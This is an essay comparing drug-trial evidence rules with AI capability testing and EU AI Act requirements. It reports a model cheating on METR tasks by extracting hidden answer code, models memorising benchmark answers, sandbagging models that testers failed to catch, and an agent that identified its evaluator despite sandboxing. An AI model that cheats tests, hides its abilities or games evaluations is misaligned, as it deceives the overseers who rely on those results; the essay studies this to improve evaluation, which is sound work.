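Letting participants pick and switch between models is a reasonable way to find out whether the leading models of mid-2025 helped novices, since people outside a trial do the same. But a regulator could not use the result to judge any one model. The drug regulation requires a company to standardise what it tests, and a company running an uplift trial on its own model could do so by fixing the version and settings. It would still need to finish quickly, because if a trial takes eight months from start to publication,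 the company may have replaced the model by then.

### What is the control when no people take part?

A drug trial needs a control because patients often recover without treatment. A model tested alone does not need one for that reason, since a programming task stays undone unless the model does it. The closest equivalent to spontaneous recovery is a lucky guess, and testers have to allow for the 25 per cent that random choice scores on questions with four possible answers. If a company only wants to know whether its model can ever do something, one well-documented success may be enough, just as a drug with an obvious effect does not need a placebo group.

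To judge whether a model's score is high, testers need something to compare it with, usually an earlier model's score, people's scores or a fixed threshold.

Testing a new AI model against an earlier one is like testing a new drug against an established one in an active-treatment trial, but it is easier to do than a trial with patients. The tester can give both models every task and start each attempt afresh, so nothing carries over from the last attempt. Random assignment is largely unnecessary because there are no mild and severe cases to divide between groups.

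This control measures only the change from one model to the next, so it can miss a large gain made in small steps. Suppose a company thoroughly reviews a new model only if it scores more than 5 points above the previous one. Six models in a row could each gain 5 points and skip the thorough review, and the sixth would score 30 points above the last model the company had thoroughly reviewed.

Comparing an AI model with people requires choosing which people to test. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how ARC Prize did this for ARC-AGI-3, its benchmark (a standard set of tasks with a scoring method) of abstract games that come without instructions. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, whom it had not selected for skill at puzzles. For each level of a game, its baseline was the median number of moves among the players who completed that level. This excludes players who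 failed, which probably makes the baseline harder for an AI model to beat.

The baseline is precise enough for an outsider to criticise, but many benchmarks have no human baseline. *Measuring what Matters*, a review of 445 language-model benchmarks by Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), found that 32.4 per cent included a comparison with people. In a test of dangerous knowledge, the result could depend on which people are chosen, because a model might do far better than the public at virology but worse than virologists. The people and the model also need similar conditions. ARC Prize cautions that in one of its setups the model could write and run its own programs, while the human players had no scratch pad.

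A fixed threshold, such as a rule that a model scoring above 60 per cent needs more safeguards, involves no comparison group. The closest equivalent in the drug regulation is the historical control, but there the FDA can examine the records of past patients. With AI, there may be no record of what happens when models that score 50 or 70 per cent are released to the public. The company therefore needs some other reason for choosing 60, however carefully it measures the score.

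### When the model cheats

AI testers could easily be required to prespecify their analysis, and some already do. But they can decide in advance how to count the results without establishing what the count means, as happened when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June.

METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. It measures length by how long the task takes a skilled person. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on the test, which METR defines as exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden method. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model it had tested in the same harness.

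METR's standard rule is to count cheating as failure, and it also reported what other rules would have given:

| Treatment of attempts with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

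The highest figure is more than 20 times the lowest. Without an existing rule, METR could have picked whichever number it preferred, and nobody could have shown that it did so to please OpenAI or alarm the public.

Drug researchers have a similar problem when patients stop treatment. An international drug guideline asks researchers to decide in advance how to count people who leave a trial or break its rules. Hong and colleagues followed this guideline and counted participants who dropped out as not having completed the tasks, much as METR counts cheating as failure. Excluding the cheating attempts resembles a drug company excluding patients who stopped taking its tablets. In METR's case, excluding these attempts removed all the data for several long tasks that would have been informative, which is why the upper end of the interval exceeds five years of full-time work.

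METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measure of what the model can do. Its standard rule fairly measures how often the model solves tasks by permitted means. But a model that cheats may also be able to do the task honestly, in which case the rule would understate its ability. It would be better to close the loophole and run the task again. METR also suspects that the wording of the instructions affects how often models cheat, so testers would need to keep that wording fixed as well.

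METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this conclusion on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress. This evidence resembles the FDA's confirmatory evidence, except that METR had no successful main measurement for it to support. The conclusion may well be right, but it depends heavily on OpenAI's numbers.

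### One model with two scores

The requirement to standardise the drug matters a great deal for AI models. ARC Prize tested OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations.

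Astra's best score was 62.7 per cent in the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent in the Provider Adapter. Those two runs also differed in reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model works through a problem before it acts. ARC Prize published results for every setting, which makes it possible to separate the two influences:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
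|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At maximum effort, switching the harness alone changes the score by 36 points. The effort setting makes a large difference in one harness and almost none in the other.

OpenAI had already noticed the effect with its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the model's low scores on the official test puzzled its staff, and that the model did much better once they retained its reasoning and compressed long conversations.

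Press coverage of Astra then mixed up the harnesses. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, news reports widely compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's did not. TNW admits it had made the same mistake. The fair comparison is between their scores in the Standard harness, 62.7 per cent for Astra and 7.8 per cent for Sol. That is still a very large improvement, but a drug company that tested its new tablet at full strength against the old one at half strength could not attribute the difference to the new drug.

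Both of Astra's scores are correct. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models on equal terms, and the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model does with the tools its maker built for it. It now publishes and labels both scores. The higher score matters more for judging dangerous abilities, since people who misuse a model will use whatever setup works best.

A tester can therefore meet the criterion by naming the exact model, harness and settings. Showing that the tested system matches the one people use is harder. An AI company can keep its own product unchanged after testing, but customers can build new harnesses around a model after its release, and the company may never see them.

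### Tests that fail correct answers

The regulation calls for "well-defined and reliable" methods of assessing the subjects' responses. Even tests of programming may fall short of this, although a computer can check whether a program works. In 2026 OpenAI audited two of the most widely used programming tests and gave up on both.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from public software projects. The model receives a description of each problem and the existing code, and writes a fix. Hidden tests then check whether the fix works. OpenAI built this version in 2024 after finding faults in the original, and three experts reviewed each candidate problem.

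*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) re-examines 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models often failed to solve. At least six engineers checked each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4 per cent. In one case, the hidden tests required a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so a working fix that used any other name would fail. Other tests required features that the description did not mention.

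The 59.4 per cent figure applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because a model kept failing them. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the full set. If a model could pass those only through luck or inside knowledge, a model with neither could score at most about 84 per cent. The best models had reached 80.9 per cent, and their progress may have slowed mostly because they were near that limit.

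The problems and their solutions are public, and OpenAI found that every leading model it checked could reproduce parts of some of them from memory. Its own GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible to solve from the description. The tests therefore lowered scores by rejecting good work, while the models' exposure to some of the answers raised them.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another test, SWE-Bench Pro, but later in the year it audited that one too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated process with a final human check judged 200 of the 731 tasks broken, while software engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

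The best models were passing 80.3 per cent of SWE-Bench Pro at the time. If only about 70 per cent of the tasks are sound, those models must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least a tenth of the whole test. This is partly because some of the hidden tests accept incomplete fixes, and partly because of copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the model-ranking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' own records.

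OpenAI deserves credit for publishing audits that made its earlier advice look bad. The audits are also worrying for tests of dangerous abilities. Finding these faults took years and several rounds of expert review, even though outsiders could inspect the public programming test. Testers keep many questions about biological weapons secret, for good reason, which means far fewer people can check them.

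A rule could still require better evidence of reliability than an expert's approval of each question. Testers could have several skilled people solve each task independently and check that the scoring method accepts their solutions. A few competent programmers would probably have exposed the fault in the `get_annotation` case, because they were unlikely to all choose the same name. This would be expensive for long tasks, but much cheaper than a trial with hundreds of patients.

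### Measuring the right thing

A test can score every answer correctly and still measure the wrong ability. Psychologists say a test has construct validity when it measures what it is supposed to measure. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review articles about benchmarks to see how developers deal with construct validity. About 78 per cent of the articles defined what the benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4 per cent offered any evidence of validity, and fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

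When a model takes a test alone, the tasks play much the same role as the patients in a drug trial, because testers want to generalise from them to other tasks of the same kind. Yet 12 per cent of the benchmarks used only material that was easy to get, and another 27 per cent relied on it partly. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators. Such an exam uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it would not predict how the model copes with larger numbers.

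In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested the validity of 56 benchmarks by running 53 models on them and comparing the rankings. If two benchmarks measure the same thing, models that do well on one should do well on the other. The rankings often agreed only weakly between safety benchmarks on the same subject. Rankings on benchmarks of abilities such as reasoning and knowledge agreed about as well across subjects as within them.

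BBQ-accuracy is a widely used score meant to measure social bias, but its rankings of models resembled those of reasoning tests more than those of other bias tests. Companies often report it as their only measure of bias, so a model may appear less biased just because it reasons better.

Two benchmarks may agree only weakly even if each measures what its developers intended, because developers may use the same word for different things. But a law that required "a validated test of biological capability" would achieve little if two tests could both fit that description and rank the same models differently.

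In drug trials, this problem arises with surrogate endpoints, and uplift trials have it too. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), published in the same month as the Cambridge trial, tested novices on biology problems at a computer. Those with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). In the Cambridge trial, which took place in a laboratory, LLM users completed the core tasks no more often than the other participants.

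Success at a computer may not carry over to a laboratory, but the contrast between the two studies does not prove this because they differed in their tasks and participants. Consistent with this possibility, both groups of Cambridge participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it. A company that wants to rely on computer tasks should therefore need evidence that they predict what people can do in a laboratory.

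### A thousand results from fifty tasks

The last drug criterion is an adequate analysis. AI testers could meet this criterion most easily, but they often don't. Bean and colleagues found that only 16 per cent of the benchmark articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Even testers who do calculate a margin of error can easily get it wrong. Suppose a company gives its model 50 tasks and runs each one 20 times. The model succeeds in 500 of the 1,000 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the standard error would be

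√(0.5 × 0.5/1,000) ≈ 0.016,

or 1.6 points. But attempts at the same task tend to have the same result, because some tasks are easy for the model and others are too hard. Measuring one patient's blood pressure 20 times does not turn that patient into 20 patients.

Suppose the correlation between two attempts at the same task is 0.5. Statisticians then divide the number of attempts by 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.5 = 10.5. The 1,000 attempts carry about as much information as 95 independent ones, and the standard error is

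√(0.5 × 0.5/95) ≈ 0.051,

or about 5 points. If the company has promised extra safeguards for any model that can do 55 per cent of such tasks, this changes the conclusion. With the naive calculation, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 47 to 53 per cent, and the model seems safely below the threshold. The correct interval runs from about 40 to 60 per cent.

Running each task more often barely helps. With 200 runs of each task, the company would have 10,000 results, worth about 99.5 independent ones. With 200 different tasks and 5 runs of each, it would have 1,000 results, but they would be worth about 333 independent ones, and the standard error would fall to 2.7 points. A rule that set a minimum number of runs would therefore encourage companies to spend money on repeat runs instead of new tasks, so the rule should be based on the number of different tasks.

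The larger standard error applies if the company wants to draw conclusions about other tasks of the same kind, which it must do to say anything about danger. If it cared only about these 50 tasks, the uncertainty would come just from variation between runs, and the standard error would be about 1.1 points. The naive figure of 1.6 is wrong for both purposes. So, like a drug company proposing a label, the company has to state its claim before anyone can tell whether its analysis is adequate.

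### The criteria side by side

The table covers the regulation's seven characteristics and its separate requirement to standardise the drug. "Met now" means at least one published evaluation has done what the criterion requires. "Can be met" means testers know how to meet the criterion, but either the evaluations described here or common practice falls short.

| Drug criterion | Uplift trial | Test of the model alone |
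|---|---|---|
| Clear objectives and method of analysis | Met now: Hong and colleagues registered both before they knew who was in which group | Met now: METR had a standing rule for cheating, though it doubts the resulting number |
| Valid comparison with a control | Met now, but harder to maintain as AI spreads through the internet | Met now for comparisons with earlier models or people; no clear counterpart for a fixed threshold |
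| Suitable subjects | Met now for novices; real attackers will not enrol | Can be met if testers sample tasks from a defined range |
| Assignment that minimises bias | Met now by randomisation | No clear counterpart, and little need for one, because every model can attempt every task |
| Measures against bias by subjects, observers and analysts | Met now for assessors and analysts; participants know what they are using | Can be met for graders; no clear counterpart for a model that may recognise a test |
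| Well-defined and reliable assessment | Met now with laboratory measurements | Can be met, but OpenAI found faults in about 30 per cent of one leading test |
| Adequate analysis of results | Met now, although the trial had too few successes for a precise answer | Can be met by allowing for repeated runs of the same task |
| Standardised test article | Can be met by fixing one model and its settings | Met now for a named model in a named harness; no clear counterpart for harnesses that users build later |

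## Can a test show that a dangerous capability is absent?

Carelessness in a trial usually hurts a drug company, because it hides the effect the company hopes to find. An AI company that tests its model for dangerous abilities usually hopes to find nothing. If the test instructions confuse the model, or the testing software crashes halfway through a task, the model fails and the company has a reason to release it with fewer safeguards. Drug companies can also benefit from careless work when they compare a new drug with an established one, but AI companies are normally in this position.

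A company can also gain from a reputation for having a very powerful model. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it considered the model so dangerous that it started an initiative of more than $100 million to secure important software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that some sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating. But a legal standard also has to work for companies that would rather not find dangerous capabilities.

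### Reversing the burden of proof

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, an assumption the tester keeps unless the data contradict it strongly enough. In a drug trial, the null hypothesis is that the drug does nothing. If AI testers copy this, they assume a model lacks a dangerous ability until they find it. To reverse the burden of proof, they would assume the model has the ability, at or above some stated level, until the developer shows otherwise.

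In the table, p is the model's success rate on a dangerous task and L is the limit that a regulator or the company has set.

| | Drug trial | AI test with the same burden | AI test with the burden reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null hypothesis | The drug has no effect | The model cannot do the task (p = 0) | The model succeeds at least as often as the limit (p ≥ L) |
| What the company usually hopes to do | Reject it | Keep it | Reject it |
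| Likely result of too little testing | The drug fails | The model passes | The model fails |

The limit has to be above zero, because no number of failures can prove that a model will never succeed.

The choice of burden of proof can decide whether a model passes. The Cambridge laboratory trial found no evidence that AI models helped novices, so the models would have passed under the ordinary burden. If the developers had needed to show that their models less than doubled a novice's chance of success, the models would have failed, because the confidence interval extended to a 2.62-fold increase.

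Reversing the burden of proof removes the developer's incentive to make too few attempts, but the developer can still benefit from making them badly. A confusing prompt lowers the model's success rate, which makes it easier to show that the rate is below the limit.

### What a run of failures proves

Suppose a model has the same chance p of succeeding on every attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who has seen only failures can find the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with them by setting this chance to 5 per cent:

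(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The result is the 95 per cent upper bound, meaning that if the true success rate were any higher, the chance of the model failing every attempt would be less than 5 per cent.

| Attempts, all failures | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
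| 299 | Just under 1% |

A few failed attempts are weak evidence that a model lacks a capability. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network with no active defenders, in which a model must complete a 32-step attack. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the whole attack, in 3 of its 10 attempts.

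If the model's true success rate was 30 per cent, about one in four testers who stopped after four attempts would have seen no success (0.7⁴, or 24 per cent). AISI gave several earlier models only five attempts at the full length. Five failures are consistent with a success rate of up to 45 per cent.

Even ten attempts give a very rough estimate. With 3 successes in 10, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 7 to 65 per cent. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of the same model finished 6 of 10 attempts when tested in May. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least this large would still appear more than a third of the time. But the newer version probably was better, because it also finished a different simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had finished that network before.

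For tests that run entirely on computers, 299 attempts may be affordable. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* puts the average cost of one long attempt at a smaller cyber task at about $10, so 299 attempts would cost about $3,000. A trial in which 299 novices each spend eight weeks in a laboratory would cost far more.

A limit of 1 per cent may also be too high. Someone with a 1 per cent chance of success per attempt has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. At $10 each, those attempts cost $1,000. To keep the chance of any success in 100 attempts below 1 per cent, the success rate per attempt must be below about 1 in 10,000, and a tester would need about 30,000 straight failures to show that. An attacker on a real network may not get 100 attempts, since the owner may notice the first one, so the right limit depends on how many attempts an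 attacker can make.

Reversing the burden also means that fairly safe models can often fail the test. A model with a true success rate of 0.5 per cent, half the limit, has only a 22 per cent chance of getting through 299 attempts without a success. A developer can improve its odds by running many more attempts and allowing a few successes, but it has to set both numbers before testing.

### Sixty failures can have one cause

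The 3/n rule assumes independent attempts, but attempts at the same task usually share a prompt, a harness and a set of tools. If a tool is broken, the model may fail 60 times for the same reason, and the tester has learned little more than from one failure. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 records of test runs, which turned up refusals and faults in tool use as well as failures of ability.

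In April, Mythos Preview could not complete AISI's second network, which simulates an industrial control system. AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily show that the model was weak at attacking industrial systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. Testers would learn almost nothing about the industrial part by repeating the test if the model kept getting stuck there.

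Repeating tasks causes a similar problem. Suppose a tester gives a model three attempts at each of 20 tasks, and all 60 attempts fail. The 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 5 per cent. But suppose the model can reliably do 10 per cent of all tasks of this kind and can never do the others. There is a 12 per cent chance (0.9²⁰) that the 20 tasks include none that it can do. In this extreme case, the tester has only 20 independent observations, and the upper bound is 14 per cent. When every attempt fails, the results do not vary, so the tester can't estimate how strongly attempts at the same task are correlated, and it is more cautious to count tasks than attempts.

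The tasks also have to be a fair sample of what an attacker might try, and attackers will look for whatever the model does best. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) mentions a system that consistently gave instructions for building bombs when people asked in Morse code. Researchers discovered this only after its release, and asking more questions in plain English would not have revealed it.

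### Elicitation is the dose

A drug trial that gives patients a tenth of the effective dose will probably find no effect, however many patients it enrols. In an AI test, elicitation (the effort to draw out what a model can do) plays the role of the dose. One part of it is easy to measure, because the tester sets how many tokens a model may use per attempt. Tokens are the small pieces of text that models read and write.

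AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model AISI tested finished the 32-step attack with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. If a tester had run 299 attempts with Mythos Preview on a budget of 10 million tokens, all of them would probably have failed, and the tester could have calculated an upper bound of 1 per cent on the model's success rate. With 100 million tokens, the same model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. The bound would be correct for 10 million tokens but badly misleading about what the model could do for anyone willing to pay for more.

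The effect of a larger token budget varies widely between tests. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models much larger budgets than usual and let them submit answers repeatedly. On a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the budget from the usual 1 million tokens to 10 million increased the average score by 11.7 percentage points. On a broad test of expert knowledge, raising it from 64,000 to 5 million added 11.9 points. On a medical test, a budget more than 600 times the usual one added only 0.3 points. Scores on software tests also rose little, partly because testers already use large budgets for them.

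In half of these runs, the software gave the model feedback on whether each answer was correct. This is realistic for hacking, where an attacker can usually see whether the attack worked, but less realistic for growing a virus, where the result may take days. AISI also suspects that larger budgets help most where a model can check its own work, so they may matter more in tests of hacking than of biology.

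A tester can check whether the dose was high enough by looking at whether the score was still rising at the end. McFadyen and colleagues compare the score at the full budget with the score at half of it, and convert the difference into points gained per tenfold increase:

g = (score at full budget − score at half budget) / log₁₀ 2.

If a model solves 37 per cent of tasks with 25 million tokens and 40 per cent with 50 million, then g, the gain per tenfold increase in tokens, is 3/0.301, or about 10 percentage points. McFadyen and colleagues treat anything below 1 point as a plateau, and all ten models they examined on AISI's smaller cyber tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. The measured scores are therefore lower bounds on what those models can do, but a developer that has to show safety needs an upper bound.

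A plateau is better evidence but can be misleading too. The curve may flatten because of a time limit, or because the model loses track of its earlier work, and a better harness might make it rise again. Methods other than giving the model more tokens, such as having several copies check each other's work, can also improve performance. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as training the model with 5 to 20 times more computing power.

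*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says there is "no clear boundary" for how much elicitation is enough, because there will always be some way to improve a model's performance. It suggests aiming for roughly the effort a motivated bad actor would make, and says that much more than that would probably be a poor use of resources.

It is sensible for testers to try as hard to elicit a dangerous capability as a bad actor would, but this only becomes a standard once somebody specifies who the bad actor is. A teenager with $100 and a government agency with a computing cluster would get very different results from the same model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) credits one developer with linking its elicitation effort to attackers' resources, but notes that the developer could have specified what those resources were and how much computing power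 it would use for further training. Without these details, an outsider can't tell whether the developer tried hard enough.

### Could the test have found it?

A positive control is the most direct way to show that a test has assay sensitivity, the ability to detect a real effect. For an AI test, this means running the same test on a model known to have the capability. If that model fails too, something is wrong with the test.

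Before April 2026, nobody had seen a model finish AISI's simulated 32-step attack, so a failure might have meant that the model was weak, the budget was too small or the simulation was faulty. Mythos Preview's three successes showed that a model could finish it with 100 million tokens. A later model's failure under the same conditions is therefore stronger evidence that the model is weak.

But this control mainly tests the task and the equipment. A prompt that works well for one company's model may work badly for another's, so the tester still needs evidence that the new model had a fair chance. If the new model is the most capable one available, there may be no stronger model to use as a control. Human experts can sometimes serve instead, by showing that the task is possible. For the most dangerous tasks, testers have to use a proxy, as with drugs approved under the FDA's Animal Rule, and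 the control can only validate that proxy.

Another approach is to hide an ability in a model and see whether testers can find it. Researchers train the model to do badly on certain tasks unless the prompt contains a password. They can prove the ability is there by using the password, and testers then try to elicit it without the password. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) used such models because researchers knew of only a few natural cases in which testers had failed to elicit an ability that a model had.

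*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest to detect sandbagging, which is when a model hides its true abilities. One team prepared five models. Two sandbagged, and three were honest but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the testers. A second team had 160 working hours to identify the sandbaggers. They read records of the models' answers, tried different prompts and examined the models' internal activity. They caught one sandbagger but missed the other and wrongly accused all three honest models.

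The testers then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. They still judged only two of the five correctly, but they found that training a sandbagging model on a single correct example from the test was enough to restore its full performance. Models that were not sandbagging sometimes improved as well, so the testers could not use the improvement to tell the two apart. This matters less to someone who only wants to know what a model can do, because they should report the higher score either way.

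Two sandbagging models are too few to prove much. By the same reasoning as the 3/n rule, a method that recovers the hidden ability in both cases might still work only 22 per cent of the time. To show that it works at least 95 per cent of the time, researchers would need it to succeed in 59 independent planted cases without a miss. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that they can't offer statistical guarantees, and that an ability hidden behind a password may be easier to recover than one that a model hides strategically.

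The method requires correct examples, which are hard to write for long, open-ended tasks. It also requires permission to train the model, which outside testers often don't get, according to AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*. A positive control can therefore show that a test catches a particular kind of hidden ability in a particular kind of model. This is much better than having no control, because a developer that has never tried one has little basis for saying that its test would have found a hidden ability.

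### A model that knows it is being tested

Sandbagging requires a model to behave differently in a test than elsewhere, so testers worry about evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Patients in a blinded drug trial also know that they are in a trial, but this knowledge affects the treatment and control groups alike, so its effect mostly cancels out when the groups are compared. A model tested alone has no control group, so to blind it, testers would have to hide the existence of the test.

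It is hard to keep an AI agent from learning where it is running. In April 2026, AISI described putting an agent in a sandbox on its research platform and taking measures to hide this from it. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

A model that recognises a test won't necessarily do worse on it, and might even do better. In December 2025, AISI reported that models could sometimes deliberately underperform when prompted to, but that it had no evidence yet of them doing so unprompted. That lack of evidence is only partly reassuring, because the auditing game showed how easily testers can miss a model that imitates a weaker one.

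Testers can check what a model writes while it works for signs that it has detected the test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends reporting any such signs along with the results, but warns that a model may detect a test without writing anything about it. Nobody yet has a good way to measure this.

The developer may also hide a dangerous capability. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* compares this to Volkswagen hiding its cars' high emissions. An AI company could train its model to do badly on known tests. It might also do so by accident, for example by trying to remove dangerous knowledge with a method that only suppresses it. An outside tester who can train the model and uses tasks the developer has not seen has a better chance of finding the hidden capability.

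### A narrower claim

According to *The Singapore Consensus*, current tests are "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour". If the law required developers to prove that a dangerous capability is absent, none could do so, and better statistics would not help.

The law does not have to require proof that a dangerous capability is absent. Drug companies don't prove that a drug has no rare side effects either. If a particular side effect appears in none of 1,000 patients, the 3/n rule shows only that it probably affects fewer than 3 in 1,000, and doctors can use that information. An AI developer could make a similarly limited claim that a named version of its model, with its safeguards switched off, failed at each of 300 different tasks drawn from a defined range. It would add that each attempt had 100 million tokens, that a team of five spent six weeks on elicitation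 and could train the model further, and that the same setup recovered planted abilities. It would conclude that an attacker with about those resources would succeed at fewer than 1 per cent of such tasks.

A regulator or a court could check most of this, and a critic could attack a specific part, for instance by showing that attackers can afford a billion tokens. The weakest part is the assumption that the model did not sandbag, or deliberately underperform, during testing. The developer can support that assumption with planted abilities and further training, but can't reliably estimate how likely it is to be true. If evidence appears that models sandbag spontaneously, claims of this kind will be much weaker.

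The claim would also need an expiry date. About a month after AISI published its first results for Mythos Preview, a newer checkpoint did better, so the claim should end when the version changes. Even if the model stays the same, people will invent new elicitation techniques, and cheaper computing will let less wealthy attackers use larger budgets. Six months might be a reasonable period for a model that runs only on the company's own computers, because the company can test it again and add safeguards if the new result is worse.

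An expiry date is much less useful for a model whose weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can download. These models are not far behind closed ones. On the 32-step network, AISI found that one of them, GLM-5.2, got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which had come out less than seven months earlier. Once people have copies, the developer can't add safeguards to them or take them back. The developer's claim that a capability is absent would have to hold for as long as anyone keeps a copy, even against elicitation techniques that nobody has invented yet.

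## How precisely does AI law now define an adequate evaluation?

No AI law yet requires a developer to make a claim as specific as one about 300 tasks, 100 million tokens and a named model version. But lawmakers have begun to address the quality of testing, and the European Union has already gone into more detail than the 1962 drug statute.

An AI regulator in the position the FDA held after 1970 might suspect that the evaluation behind a developer's report was poor. To reject the report without first hearing a week of expert testimony, she would need a requirement that it plainly fails to meet.

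### Protocols that nobody had written

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since August 2025, covers companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk", which in practice means the most advanced models. These companies must evaluate their models "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". They must also carry out and document adversarial testing, which means trying to make a model do harmful things.

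If there were a standard protocol for testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon, the official could compare the report with it. But Paskov, Berglund and Smith (2024), fellows at the research organisation RAND, pointed out that no standards existed to promote the quality of such evaluations, even though the EU had just become the first jurisdiction to mandate them. Much as Congress did in 1962, European legislators made a kind of evidence compulsory and left others to define it.

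A "state of the art" standard has an advantage over a fixed list because it rises as testers get better. The FDA similarly refused in 1985 to promise that a study would stay acceptable if scientific standards changed. However, someone has to decide what counts as state of the art at the time of the test, and AI evaluators agree on much less than drug researchers did in the 1960s.

### What the Code of Practice adds

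The details are in a Code of Practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the code's safety chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test their models. Independent experts drafted the chapter over nine months, with comments from companies and civil society.

The Code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a company can follow the Code or demonstrate compliance in another appropriate way. Article 55 requires a company that follows neither the Code nor a European standard to show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which repeats the word "adequate" that caused so much trouble in drug law.

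The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* distinguishes two levels of testing. While a company develops and runs a model, it conducts "lighter-touch" evaluations at trigger points it chooses, such as a certain amount of training. These need not meet the scientific criteria in the Code's Appendix 3. Those criteria apply to the evaluations in the full risk assessment, which the company must carry out before it puts the model on the market. This is sensible, since companies would run fewer tests if every test had to meet the full criteria. Drug companies also do a lot of early testing that would never count as substantial evidence.

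Appendix 3 requires signatories to ensure three scientific qualities:

- **Internal validity** means that the result is correct within the test's own setting. The Code's examples of supporting evidence include large enough samples, measures of statistical significance and power, control of confounding variables, and keeping test questions out of the training data.
- **External validity** means that the result is a good guide to what the model will do outside the test.
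- **Reproducibility** means that other people can get consistent results with the same inputs, code and conditions.

Paskov and colleagues had proposed the same three qualities in 2024, along with a fourth, portability.

Together, these terms cover much of the drug regulation. Internal validity covers the drug criteria on valid comparison, bias and analysis. Reproducibility requires a developer to know exactly which model and settings it tested, just as a drug company must know what is in its tablets. External validity corresponds roughly to the rule that a company must test its drug on people who have the disease.

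External validity is also the hardest of the three to establish. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the non-profit Redwood Research said it is "very difficult" to make sure evaluators can learn much from results beyond the settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said uncertainty grows as testers move from single models to systems of several agents.

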